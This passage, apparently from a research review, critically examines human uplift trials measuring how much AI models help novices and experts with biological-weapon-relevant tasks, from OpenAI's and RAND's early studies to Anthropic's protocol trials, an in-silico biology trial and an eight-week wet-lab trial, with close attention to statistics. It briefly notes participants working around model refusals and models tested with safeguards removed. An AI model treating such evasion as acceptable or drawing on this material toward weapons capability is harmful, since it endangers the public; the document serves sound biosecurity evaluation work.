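Innovation scores were low in every group, and access to GPT-4 did not make people faster. The gain in completeness may partly reflect how much people wrote down. OpenAI noted that language models produce long answers, while someone searching the internet may find a detail and not record it, even if they think it is important.

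The table shows a larger gain for experts than for students, but this doesn't establish that experts benefit more from AI. The two groups used different versions of GPT-4. Experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. By one automated count, about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The students were also older and better trained than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. Any of these differences, or chance, could have affected the gap between the two gains.

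### Was the gain significant?

Whether the experts' gain counts as a finding depends on the significance threshold. OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures for each of five questions, separately for experts and students, which makes 50 possible comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect, we would expect two or three of the 50 to look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving a threshold of 0.1% for 50 tests. No difference was significant after the correction.

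OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, though, that the difference would have been significant if the company had assessed only total accuracy, which would not have required the correction.

The correction has a good justification, because without it researchers can run many tests, pick the most striking result afterwards and present it as the purpose of the study. But total accuracy is the most obvious single summary of how well people did, so choosing it is not arbitrary. Many of the other comparisons overlap with it or with each other, which makes Bonferroni's method stricter than it needs to be. OpenAI also pointed out that standard significance tests are designed to prevent false alarms, whereas in a safety test a missed danger could do much more harm.

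OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement and need less evidence to do so. If it had named total accuracy as its main outcome before the study began, there would be little left to dispute. The study doesn't show that GPT-4 gave no help. On the published results, it's reasonable to think that GPT-4 probably helped somewhat, though the study is too small to settle the matter.

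OpenAI was unsure what size of gain would matter, so it chose a score of 8 out of 10 as a level of concern and counted how many people reached it. On almost every question, more people reached it with GPT-4 than without it, but the differences were not statistically significant. Nobody knows whether raising a person's score from 7 to 8 changes their chance of causing harm.

In March, Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the RAND and OpenAI studies were so limited that people should use them to shape further research, not as definitive answers. That was sound advice, but it soon became less pressing because both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

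### Anthropic's trials

In 2025 Anthropic reported a much clearer effect. It gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans with a detailed rubric. People with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and had substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic had by then strengthened its safeguards for Opus 4 as a precaution.

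Anthropic attributes the difference from RAND's result to large improvements in models since 2023. This is probably part of the explanation. But Anthropic's participants also had a model without safeguards, while RAND's teams faced refusals, and the studies used different time limits and scoring. The two results therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from better models.

Later trials set a narrower and harder task. Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs but no expertise in weapons or defence to write a complete protocol for a demanding, already published virology procedure. They had 16 hours of working time. The rubric has 96 points and 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released with the model in April 2026, compares results for several models.

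| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview with tools, working alone | 5 attempts | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six who had only the internet. Readers of Anthropic's chart estimate that the average scores were about 64% of the available points with the model and 37% without it. The online summary *RSP Evaluations* gives 27% for the control group, perhaps because Anthropic also ran a separate control group for the earlier Opus 4.5 trial.

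No participant produced a complete protocol. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview and the best written with Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures. Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 critical failures notable, and no group's average came close.

The table also suggests how noisy such small trials are. Users of Opus 4.6 made one more critical failure on average than users of the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may be worse at this task, but chance and differences between the trials are at least as plausible as explanations. For instance, the Opus 4.5 participants could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three days. Anthropic warns that such differences may have affected the results. The same caution applies to the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, even though that gap is larger.

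Mythos Preview did about as well alone as the biologists who used it, so the biologists added little to the quality of the document, at least on average. This makes it harder to treat the score as a measure of what a person has become able to do. The UK AI Security Institute has also tested how well people, including novices, write protocols with AI.

### When experts judge the help directly

Anthropic ran a separate trial of Mythos Preview in which ten PhD biologists each had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a catastrophe. Its account describes no control group. Outside graders judged how much the model had contributed to each plan and how likely the plan was to work. They rated no plan as both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. They also found that the model sometimes built on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

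Judging uplift from a finished plan is harder than comparing a group that used AI with one that didn't, because the grader has to estimate what the writer would have achieved without AI. Anthropic's investigators have the same problem when they assess real misuse.

In expert red-teaming, specialists test the model themselves and rate how much it helps. Anthropic's scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few people in the world could offer. More than a dozen experts tested Mythos Preview, and the median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert a meaningful amount of time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4.

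Several of these experts concluded that the model helped most where the user knew least. One suggested another explanation, that people are worse at noticing mistakes outside their own field. If so, self-reports will tend to overstate the model's help most among people with the least training, the group that misuse researchers worry about most.

By the time Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still judged that the model was below its capability threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

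In September 2026, Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 using expert ratings, a planning exercise and automated tests, and reported no new comparison with an internet-only group. The company says it may skip laborious methods such as uplift trials for some models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. Skipping them saves money and effort but leaves gaps in any record of how uplift changes from model to model.

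In the planning exercise, teams wrote plans to defend a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Anthropic paired five biologists with people skilled in using language models, so that poor prompting would be less likely to hold the biologists back. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

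Anthropic takes this as a sign that generalists with AI can largely make up for missing expertise in such a task. That may be right, but there were only five teams, all of them had access to the model, and nobody measured how far apart generalists and specialists would have been without it. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but their opinion cannot replace that comparison.

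### Small panels and secret rubrics

With few graders, one person can change the result. Two of the chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 thought it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third found it so weak as an assistant that they gave it a 0. RAND's eight graders mostly agreed even before they discussed the plans, but they all read the same documents, whereas Anthropic's experts each rated scenarios they had developed with the model. A low rating from one of Anthropic's experts may come from a strict expert, a harder scenario or unhelpful prompts, and three ratings are too few to tell which.

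*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique from September 2026, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably could not replace the rare specialists needed for a novel weapon. It objected that this conclusion relied too heavily on the subjective judgements of perhaps fewer than ten experts. It also criticised Anthropic for disclosing no outside assessment of the chemical and biological findings, although the company had given outsiders an early version of the model to test for other risks.

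Outsiders can't easily check the grading. OpenAI withheld its full list of tasks and its rubric because publishing them could help an attacker, and Anthropic gives the number of points and critical failures but not the full list. This secrecy is hard to avoid, since a detailed account of what makes a plan good is close to a plan itself. But without the details, readers can't judge whether a rubric measures the right things, or whether a score of 0.6 in one study is better than a 6 out of 10 in another. The critique proposes that an independent assessor see all the non-public data and publish conclusions, as SecureBio did for one of Anthropic's broader risk reports.

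### From a good plan to a completed act

Even a perfect protocol would be much harder to carry out than to write, as the staff of the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk found. Anthropic acknowledges this problem with its own virology task, which it considers difficult even for experts to carry out.

Average scores also do not translate directly into chances of success. If any one critical failure is enough to ruin a procedure, a protocol with four critical failures would fail just as surely as one with ten. AI could therefore raise the average score substantially without making success more likely, and then greatly increase the chance of success by removing the last few failures. In the Mythos Preview trial, nobody wrote a complete protocol with or without the model, so counting only complete protocols would have given a success rate of zero in both groups and hidden the improvement between them.

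But a flawed plan doesn't prove safety either, because these studies end when participants hand in their documents, before anyone can learn from a failed attempt. A real attacker could notice a failure, go back to the model and try again, as the people in Yemen did after their rocket test. Whether that would fix the remaining mistakes depends partly on whether the attacker could recognise them. Anthropic's reviewers of Mythos 5.1 observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while those who didn't tended to carry them forward.

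## Trials on written and computer-based biology tasks

Experts who grade an attack plan have to judge whether it would work. Questions with known answers, or computer tasks with a clear result, avoid much of that judgement. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used eight sets of such tasks, all relevant to biosecurity, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. "In silico" means done on a computer, and "dual-use" means useful for both good and harmful purposes. The trial was a joint project of SecureBio, researchers at Oxford and Berkeley, and Scale AI, a company that produces data and tests for AI developers.

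### How the trial worked

Zhang and colleagues counted people as novices if they had little or no experience with complex biological experiments. Ten people, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, psychology or film, answered the questions in six of the task sets over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the two sets of computing tasks, usually one task each.

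The ten alternated between working with and without AI from question to question, so differences in their ability would largely cancel out. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 47 to work either with or without AI. Participants using AI could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude models, and compare the answers. Those working without it searched the web with AI summaries hidden.

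All participants had plenty of time, with limits of an hour and a half for most multiple-choice questions, four to six hours for harder ones, five hours for most computing tasks and 13 hours for a long virology design exercise. Every half hour, they submitted their best answer so far and rated their confidence in it.

### From about 5% to just over 17%

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with AI, a gain of roughly 12 percentage points that made it about three and a half times as high. The paper's headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the results section shows that this figure is an odds ratio. If the rate without AI was exactly 5%, the interval corresponds to a rate with AI of between 12% and 27%, so even the low end would more than double novices' accuracy.

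Both rates are statistical estimates that adjust for variability, so they differ from the average scores on particular tests. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the average score was 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. On a test about practical work with human pathogens, it was 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it. The scores of people using AI also improved on most task sets as they kept working, while the scores of people using a search engine without AI hardly changed.

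Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight task sets. The exception was the 13-hour virology exercise, the trial's longest task and the one closest to misuse. Novices with AI averaged 53.4% on it and the control group averaged 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant, so the exercise provides no evidence of uplift. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, which people then had to interpret but not find. That is plausible, but only about 15 people did the exercise, so it could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

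### Novices with AI against experts without it

Four of the tests had an expert baseline, and novices with AI scored above it on three. They scored 27.7% on virology troubleshooting, compared with 22.2% for experts, and 41.3% on work with human pathogens, compared with 31.0%. Experts scored higher on molecular biology techniques, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues, while novices had up to 90 minutes. With 90 minutes, the experts might have closed a gap of five or ten points. But novices without AI had the same time limit as novices with AI and scored far lower, so extra time does not explain how well the novices with AI did. It is still striking that, on some hard written tests, novices with AI and up to 90 minutes outscored specialists who worked without AI for 30 minutes or less.

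No experts in the trial used AI, so the results can't show whether AI narrows the gap between novices and experts or helps both equally.

### People with models against models alone

Zhang and colleagues also gave the tests to the models without a human user. On most tests, the best model scored higher on its own than novices did with access to several models.

| Test | Novices with AI | AI alone |
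|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology techniques | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| General biology research skills | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Work with human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average of models) |
| Very hard questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

On the molecular biology test, novices would have roughly doubled their score by copying the best model's answers, so they failed to elicit what the models could do. But this comparison somewhat overstates the score a real user could expect from AI alone, because the best model was identified only once the scores were known, and the novices had no answer key to tell them which model to trust.

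Questions posted online or extra research time could account for the novices' lead in the last row of the table, so that row doesn't establish that people add something on harder questions. A few participants found questions from that test posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. Participants also had hours to research each question, whereas the models answered in a single attempt.

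Part of the difficulty is that people word their questions differently from test questions. *ChatBench* (2025) looked at questions that a model answered correctly in all 50 attempts on its own, but that people using the model got wrong. In only 36% of more than 300 such conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o had the model given the user the right answer. In the others, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer. Most of these users had not opened with anything close to the original wording of the question.

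A model that performs well alone may give its users no benefit. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study of 1,298 people, models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using sources of their choice. In the biology trial, the novices also fell short of the models, but they did much better than their control group. A model's own score is therefore a poor guide to how much a person will gain from it. Scale AI concludes that a model's capability alone does not determine the risk.

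These trials measure a model's ability together with its users' skill at eliciting it, so uplift could grow without any new model as people get better at using existing ones. Some participants in this trial had already worked on testing models or writing prompts but still left much of the models' ability unused. A determined attacker with more practice might get more from the same models than these averages suggest.

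A model's score when working alone isn't a reliable upper limit either. A test gives the model a complete, well-worded question, whereas someone with a real project first has to notice that something is wrong and then describe it. Users who add their own knowledge might also do better than the model alone.

Novices need to tell good answers from bad ones, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects them to fail at this. Zhang and colleagues found that 83% of participants with AI tried to verify the models' answers, but they were still badly overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, they averaged only about 45% accuracy, compared with about 35% for people without AI. More deference to the models was associated with higher scores on these tests, which makes sense when the model knows more than the user, but the same habit would also carry the model's mistakes into the user's work.

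According to the researchers' coding of written notes, 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. However, many of the questions may have been too harmless to trigger a refusal.

### Objections to the trial

The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objects that a fourfold improvement sounds impressive, but rates of 5% and 17% mean novices were still wrong most of the time. This is a fair criticism of the headline, but the low rates partly reflect strict marking. On three of the tests, participants had to pick every correct statement from a list of four to ten, with no credit for nearly right answers. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in about a thousand with ten. Specialists scored only 22% to 33% on these tests, so 17% is closer to expert performance than to a perfect score.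 Zhang and colleagues also measured how many changes each answer would need to become correct, and by that measure novices with AI were ahead at every checkpoint.

The harder objection is that test questions are a poor substitute for real work. *Novice Uplift?* argues that only the 13-hour exercise was truly dual-use, and that AI made no clear difference on it. A University of Virginia commentary, *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), treats the trial as evidence about knowledge and reasoning. It contrasts this with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which tested physical skills and found no significant gain from AI on the main outcome. Chan and colleagues similarly infer that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

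Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only digital tasks, and call the step to physical laboratories an urgent open question. They also write that people with limited experience can now perform tasks that once took years of formal training, such as designing experiments. This claim goes further than their evidence, because answering a question about an experiment is only one part of designing it, and novices with AI still gave more wrong answers than right ones on most of these tests.

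The available models also changed about halfway through the study, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the researchers added it because real users would have had it too. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results, which largely resolves the concern about consistency. Newer models have since overtaken all those in the trial, so it is best read as a record of what novices could do with AI in mid-2025.

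A more serious weakness is that only ten people answered the six sets of questions. Their nearly 400 attempts are enough to compare conditions across many questions, but ten people can't represent novices in general, and a different ten might have used the models much better or worse. Participants also knew when they had AI, which could have affected their effort. Someone could have secretly used a model in the control condition, but the researchers think this is unlikely because most of those who answered the written questions were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for high scores.

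### Protocol writing and the misread odds ratio

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for a virology procedure. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people with AI as for those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

AISI scores the feasibility of AI-written protocols out of ten, and a score below five means at least one essential part is missing. It has confirmed in a laboratory that some of the protocols work, which gives the scale firmer support than expert opinion alone. But by late 2024, AISI had seen models write feasible protocols without human help. As in the planning studies, a participant may therefore have succeeded just by handing in what the model wrote.

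News coverage made the result sound larger than it was. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI makes a non-expert "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol. AISI had written "higher odds", and the two phrases mean different things. If p is the success rate without AI, written as a fraction, then:

risk ratio = odds ratio ÷ (1 − p + p × odds ratio)

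The table applies this formula to AISI's odds ratio of 4.7, using invented success rates for the control group.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 30% | 67% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

All four rows have the same odds ratio, but only the first comes close to the news report's claim. The claim can't be true if more than about 21% of the control group succeeded, because 4.7 times that rate is more than 100%. AISI's report gives neither the success rates nor the number of participants, so readers can't tell which row is closest to the actual results.

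Medical researchers have long had this problem. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* describes an arthritis trial in which 59% of patients improved on the drug and 26% on a placebo. The published odds ratio was 4.0, but patients on the drug were only about 2.2 times as likely to improve. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* notes that journalists and other readers naturally take odds ratios to mean "times more likely", even when researchers word them carefully. The researchers in the biology trial made the same mistake when they wrote "4.16 times more accurate" in their summary, though it made little difference there because success was rare.

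The figures of 4.16 and 4.7 are close, but they could describe very different gains. The first corresponds to about 12 extra successes per 100 attempts. The second could mean 3 or 4 extra if almost nobody in AISI's control group succeeded, or more than 30 if half the group did.

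## Trials in a working laboratory

A person who can answer questions about an experiment, or write a sound protocol for it, may still fail to carry it out. To find out whether AI helps with the physical work, researchers have to put novices in a laboratory and test what they make. Hong and colleagues published the largest such trial in February 2026. They described earlier trials as rare, and either short or limited to ten people or fewer.

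### How the eight-week trial worked

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. It accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, but 84% scored 10 or less out of 30 on a survey of biology experience.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group, using a public source of random numbers so that outsiders can check the assignment. Both groups could search the web, watch videos and read papers, textbooks and online forums, but could not post questions or message anyone for help. The AI group could also use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, including two that came out during the trial. All the models ran without safety classifiers. Everyone took the same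 four-hour course in using language models before the draw.

Participants attempted five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The researchers gave them the goal of each task, but participants had to find their own methods and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus made up the "core sequence", which imitates the main work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three.

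These were proxy tasks, and the researchers kept them unconnected so that nobody could combine the products into anything dangerous. The virus could not copy itself. Active Site notes that scientists generally consider it easier to make than some viruses that cause disease, so making it would not guarantee success with those.

Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who assessed their work did not. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and put both groups' samples into one set before testing. Instruments then measured most of the results against fixed pass marks, which left much less to judgement than grading a written plan does.

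The researchers also registered the trial publicly before it began, and their analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group. This prevents people from choosing the most flattering outcome afterwards. After the trial ended, they cut the pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of the original, because the small quantities they had supplied made the original target unrealistic. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. They made both changes while still blinded, so they did not know which group the changes would favour.

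The trial was partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, which might prefer a finding of no uplift. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board and gave advice on the design, but Hong and colleagues say it had no authority over the design. The blinding and the registered plans protect against bias better than that assurance does, because outsiders can check them.

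### Nine successes

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without it. The risk ratio is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

If one of the successful control participants had made a mistake in the last week that ruined their work, and one more AI user had narrowly succeeded, the counts would be five with AI and four without, and the risk ratio would rise from 0.79 to 1.23. A second pair of changes would make the counts six and three and the ratio 1.97, so luck affecting four people could change the apparent effect of AI from a small reduction in success to a doubling.

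The trial's significance test calculated how often random assignment alone would put at least four of the nine successes in the AI group. This would happen about 76% of the time, which is the published P-value of 0.759. For the result to pass the usual 5% threshold, at least eight of the nine would have had to be AI users, which only an enormous effect could have produced.

Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size expecting 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, or roughly 14 and 31 people. That would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference, but fewer people finished. The outside experts and forecasters whom Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* had also expected many more people to succeed. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance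 of detecting a true doubling of novices' odds of success, so it would probably have missed one. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

With nine successes in the trial, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the control group to 6.9 points in favour of AI. The data are not compatible with the gain of nearly 22 points that the researchers had planned for, but they are compatible with the planned ratio between the groups' success rates, which was about 2.1. The trial is therefore evidence against AI helping many more novices succeed, but it does not rule out AI roughly doubling a small number of successes.

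Some participants were evidently much more capable or persistent than the rest. In the control group, 55% succeeded at growing cells, 18% at assembling DNA and 12% at producing the virus. If success at one task were unrelated to success at another, about one person in that group would have completed all three, but five did. Participants had to grow cells successfully before attempting the virus, which explains part of the gap, but even allowing for that, fewer than two people would have completed all three.

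The best predictor that Hong and colleagues found was a test of nonverbal reasoning. A score one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average person and someone in the top sixth, was associated with nearly twice the odds of success at growing cells. Access to AI was associated with a similar increase, to about 1.8 times the odds by the trial's counts. Prior biology experience made no visible difference, which is unsurprising because everyone had so little of it. The reasoning scores come from 127 people tested at the end of the trial, so they leave out many dropouts. Still, differences between novices appear to matter as much as access to AI, and the average result may be a poor guide to how far the most successful few would get.

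### What the other tasks add

More people succeeded at the individual tasks, so these give a clearer comparison. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all 153 participants.

The difference between the groups came closest to statistical significance in growing cells, where 53 of the 77 people with AI succeeded (68.8%), compared with 42 of the 76 without it (55.3%, P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025).

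That second figure passes the usual 5% threshold, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The test was one-sided, like OpenAI's. The researchers ran the same kind of test on four separate tasks and didn't correct for multiple comparisons, because they considered each task to reflect a different skill. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the threshold to 1.25%, which the result would have missed. Attendance was also determined after random assignment, so excluding people who attended less often could have unbalanced the groups, although 64 people remained in each.

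In addition, people with AI typically needed three attempts to succeed at growing cells, compared with four for people without it. The group with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average, counting people who never succeeded as having taken the whole trial. Together, these results make it likely that the models gave novices modest help with this task.

More than half of the control group learned to grow cells to a set standard in eight weeks, with no teacher and no AI. Hong and colleagues note that this challenges the assumption that such work depends on tacit knowledge passed on by a mentor. The result also fits SecureBio's view that people can learn basic laboratory skills within weeks. The low success rates on the harder tasks fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that combining many such skills is much more difficult.

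### The pooled estimate

Because so few people finished the core sequence, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together. They assumed that each participant has an underlying skill level that affects every task, and that AI's effects on different tasks are similar but not identical. Under those assumptions, the many successes and failures on the easier tasks also provide information about the harder ones.

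| Estimate | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Probability that AI helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, from the nine successes alone | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Not calculated |
| Core sequence, using all five tasks | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | 78% |
| A typical task of this kind | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 86% |

The intervals in the last two rows are credible intervals. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies inside. The first and third rows have the same upper limit by coincidence.

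The first two rows cover the same people doing the same work, but AI appears to have made success less likely in one and more likely in the other. The difference comes from the other tasks, where the AI group mostly did better. The second row is more trustworthy if AI's help with easy tasks predicts its help with hard ones. That seems plausible for general help, such as finding a method or planning one's time. It is less plausible if people fail at hard tasks for reasons specific to those tasks, and the AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA, with 12 successes to the control group's 14.

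Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after they had seen how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they registered in advance. They tried several versions of the model and got broadly similar pooled estimates, so the result is less likely to depend on one arbitrary choice.

Even the pooled estimate is consistent with AI having no effect or making things slightly worse. But a very large effect is unlikely, with only about a 2.5% probability that AI multiplied success on a typical task by more than 2.62. In the trial of written and computer-based tasks by Zhang and colleagues, the odds ratio was 4.16, which corresponds to a risk ratio of about 3.5 because novices rarely succeeded without AI. The two trials differed in their participants and scoring, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the models of mid-2025 helped more with questions than with bench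 work. Amodei estimated that models were by then perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in some areas. A doubling is well within the pooled estimate's interval, but a tripling is outside it, at least for novices doing this kind of work.

### Progress that did not reach the end

When most people fail a task, counting only successes treats someone who nearly finished the same as someone who never started. The researchers therefore divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead on every step except the last step of assembling DNA. Active Site's summary instead says the AI group was ahead on 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception. In a further analysis, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

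A lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead at every later step. Some steps also took little skill, such as reporting that you had begun or asking for materials, whether or not they were the right ones. Ten people in each group passed a later checkpoint that the researchers had registered in advance for the virus task.

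The pattern still matters for misuse, because a person has to start the work to finish it. Novices who start sooner and get further might succeed more often if they had longer than eight weeks, or they might equally get stuck at the same late step for months. The trial can't show which would happen, because it stopped on the same day for everyone.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. The researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory, and randomly assigned five to use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet and five to use the internet alone. All ten attempted the same routine three-day procedure with harmless bacteria, and the researchers used an instrument to check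 whether it had worked.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. Those who failed could try again. The published totals after two attempts are four of five with AI and three of five without, but the text describes only one extra success in the group without AI, which would make its total two.

With only ten people, none of these differences is strong evidence of an effect. If AI made no difference, random assignment would still produce a lead of three to one or greater about a quarter of the time, and a lead of four to three or greater half the time. To reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, the AI group would have needed roughly four successes to none.

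The design also tended to hide any uplift. When participants got stuck, an expert offered them a little help, because the researchers wanted everyone to get through as much of the procedure as possible. This kept some people from failing, including people without AI. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the procedure could not show uplift clearly because too many of the control group could complete it. They argue that the ideal task is one that almost nobody can finish without AI.

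The eight-week trial shows a drawback of that ideal. Its core sequence was hard enough that only 7% of the control group finished, but the AI group found it just as hard, so the trial produced only nine successes and very little information. A task can distinguish between the groups only if AI helps a good number of people finish it, and nobody knows beforehand whether it will.

The pilot's more useful findings came from watching volunteers work. In early sessions, the researchers offered a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound, expecting it to suit beginners. Volunteers found it distracting and went back to reading text. It also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model didn't seem to have this problem, but volunteers said that reading its long answers slowed their work.

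Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude from this that formal significance tests don't make sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much and the samples will always be too small. They would prefer detailed records of where each person succeeded, failed or got bad advice. Such records can explain why a group did well or badly, but they can't show on their own whether the people with AI would have done just as well without it. That requires comparing groups large enough for individual differences to even out. The eight-week trial had both random assignment and detailed records, and other researchers have since reexamined the records.

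### What the notebooks showed

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on assembling DNA, the task on which the AI group had done slightly worse than the control group. For this task, a person first has to choose the right materials and method, which can be done entirely on a computer, and then carry out the work by hand.

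In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who asked for materials had requested the right ones, so they seemed to have passed the first part. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so the other 44 appeared to have failed at the lab work. This would be strong evidence that practical skill was the obstacle.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the original coding had been too generous. Many of the 56 had asked for several options at once, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. The new analysis instead counted what each person used in their last attempt, according to their notebook.

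| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Took part in the trial | 77 |
| Asked for materials | 60 |
| Used a workable choice of materials | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

So only 29 people went into their last attempt with any chance of success. Of these, 12 succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 and 21% of all 56. Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never asked for materials, 31 made a choice or used a method that could not work, and only 17 failed after getting both right.

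Bad advice from the models, and not only a lack of manual skill, contributed to those 31 failures. The transcripts show that the models often got a question wrong that required no manual skill. Hong and colleagues had also reported that the models frequently recommended the wrong materials, and that AI users asked for materials sooner than the control group but were no better at asking for the right ones.

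The 41% comes from only 29 people, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%. It is also, as Rodriguez and colleagues say, the highest reasonable figure for practical success, because the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. Those who chose correctly may have been more careful or able in general, and so better with their hands too.

On the generous assumption that all 60 people had received good advice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, compared with the 18% of the control group who did. So correcting the models' mistakes could at most have turned a slight disadvantage on this task into a substantial gain, and most people would still have failed.

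These counts cover only the AI group. Fourteen people in the control group completed the same task without a model, so people could reach a workable choice using the internet alone. Without the same breakdown for the control group, it is unclear whether bad advice left AI users worse off than a search engine would have, or merely no better off.

Rodriguez and colleagues also tested models from 2026 and found that they no longer made several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models had made. The older models also handled badly written questions much worse. They therefore expect that a trial with current models could find greater uplift. That is reasonable, but it rests on the quality of the models' advice, and good advice is not always enough, since 17 people failed despite having a workable choice and method.

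### Practical skill, weak models or inexperienced users

There are three main explanations for why the AI group did no better overall. The work may require practical skill that advice can't supply, the models of mid-2025 may have been too unreliable, or the participants may not have known how to use them. All three probably contributed, and the evidence gives some idea of how much each did.

Besides those 17 failures, the best support for the first comes from what participants said. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that watching someone do a procedure taught them more than reading about it. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that models would have helped.

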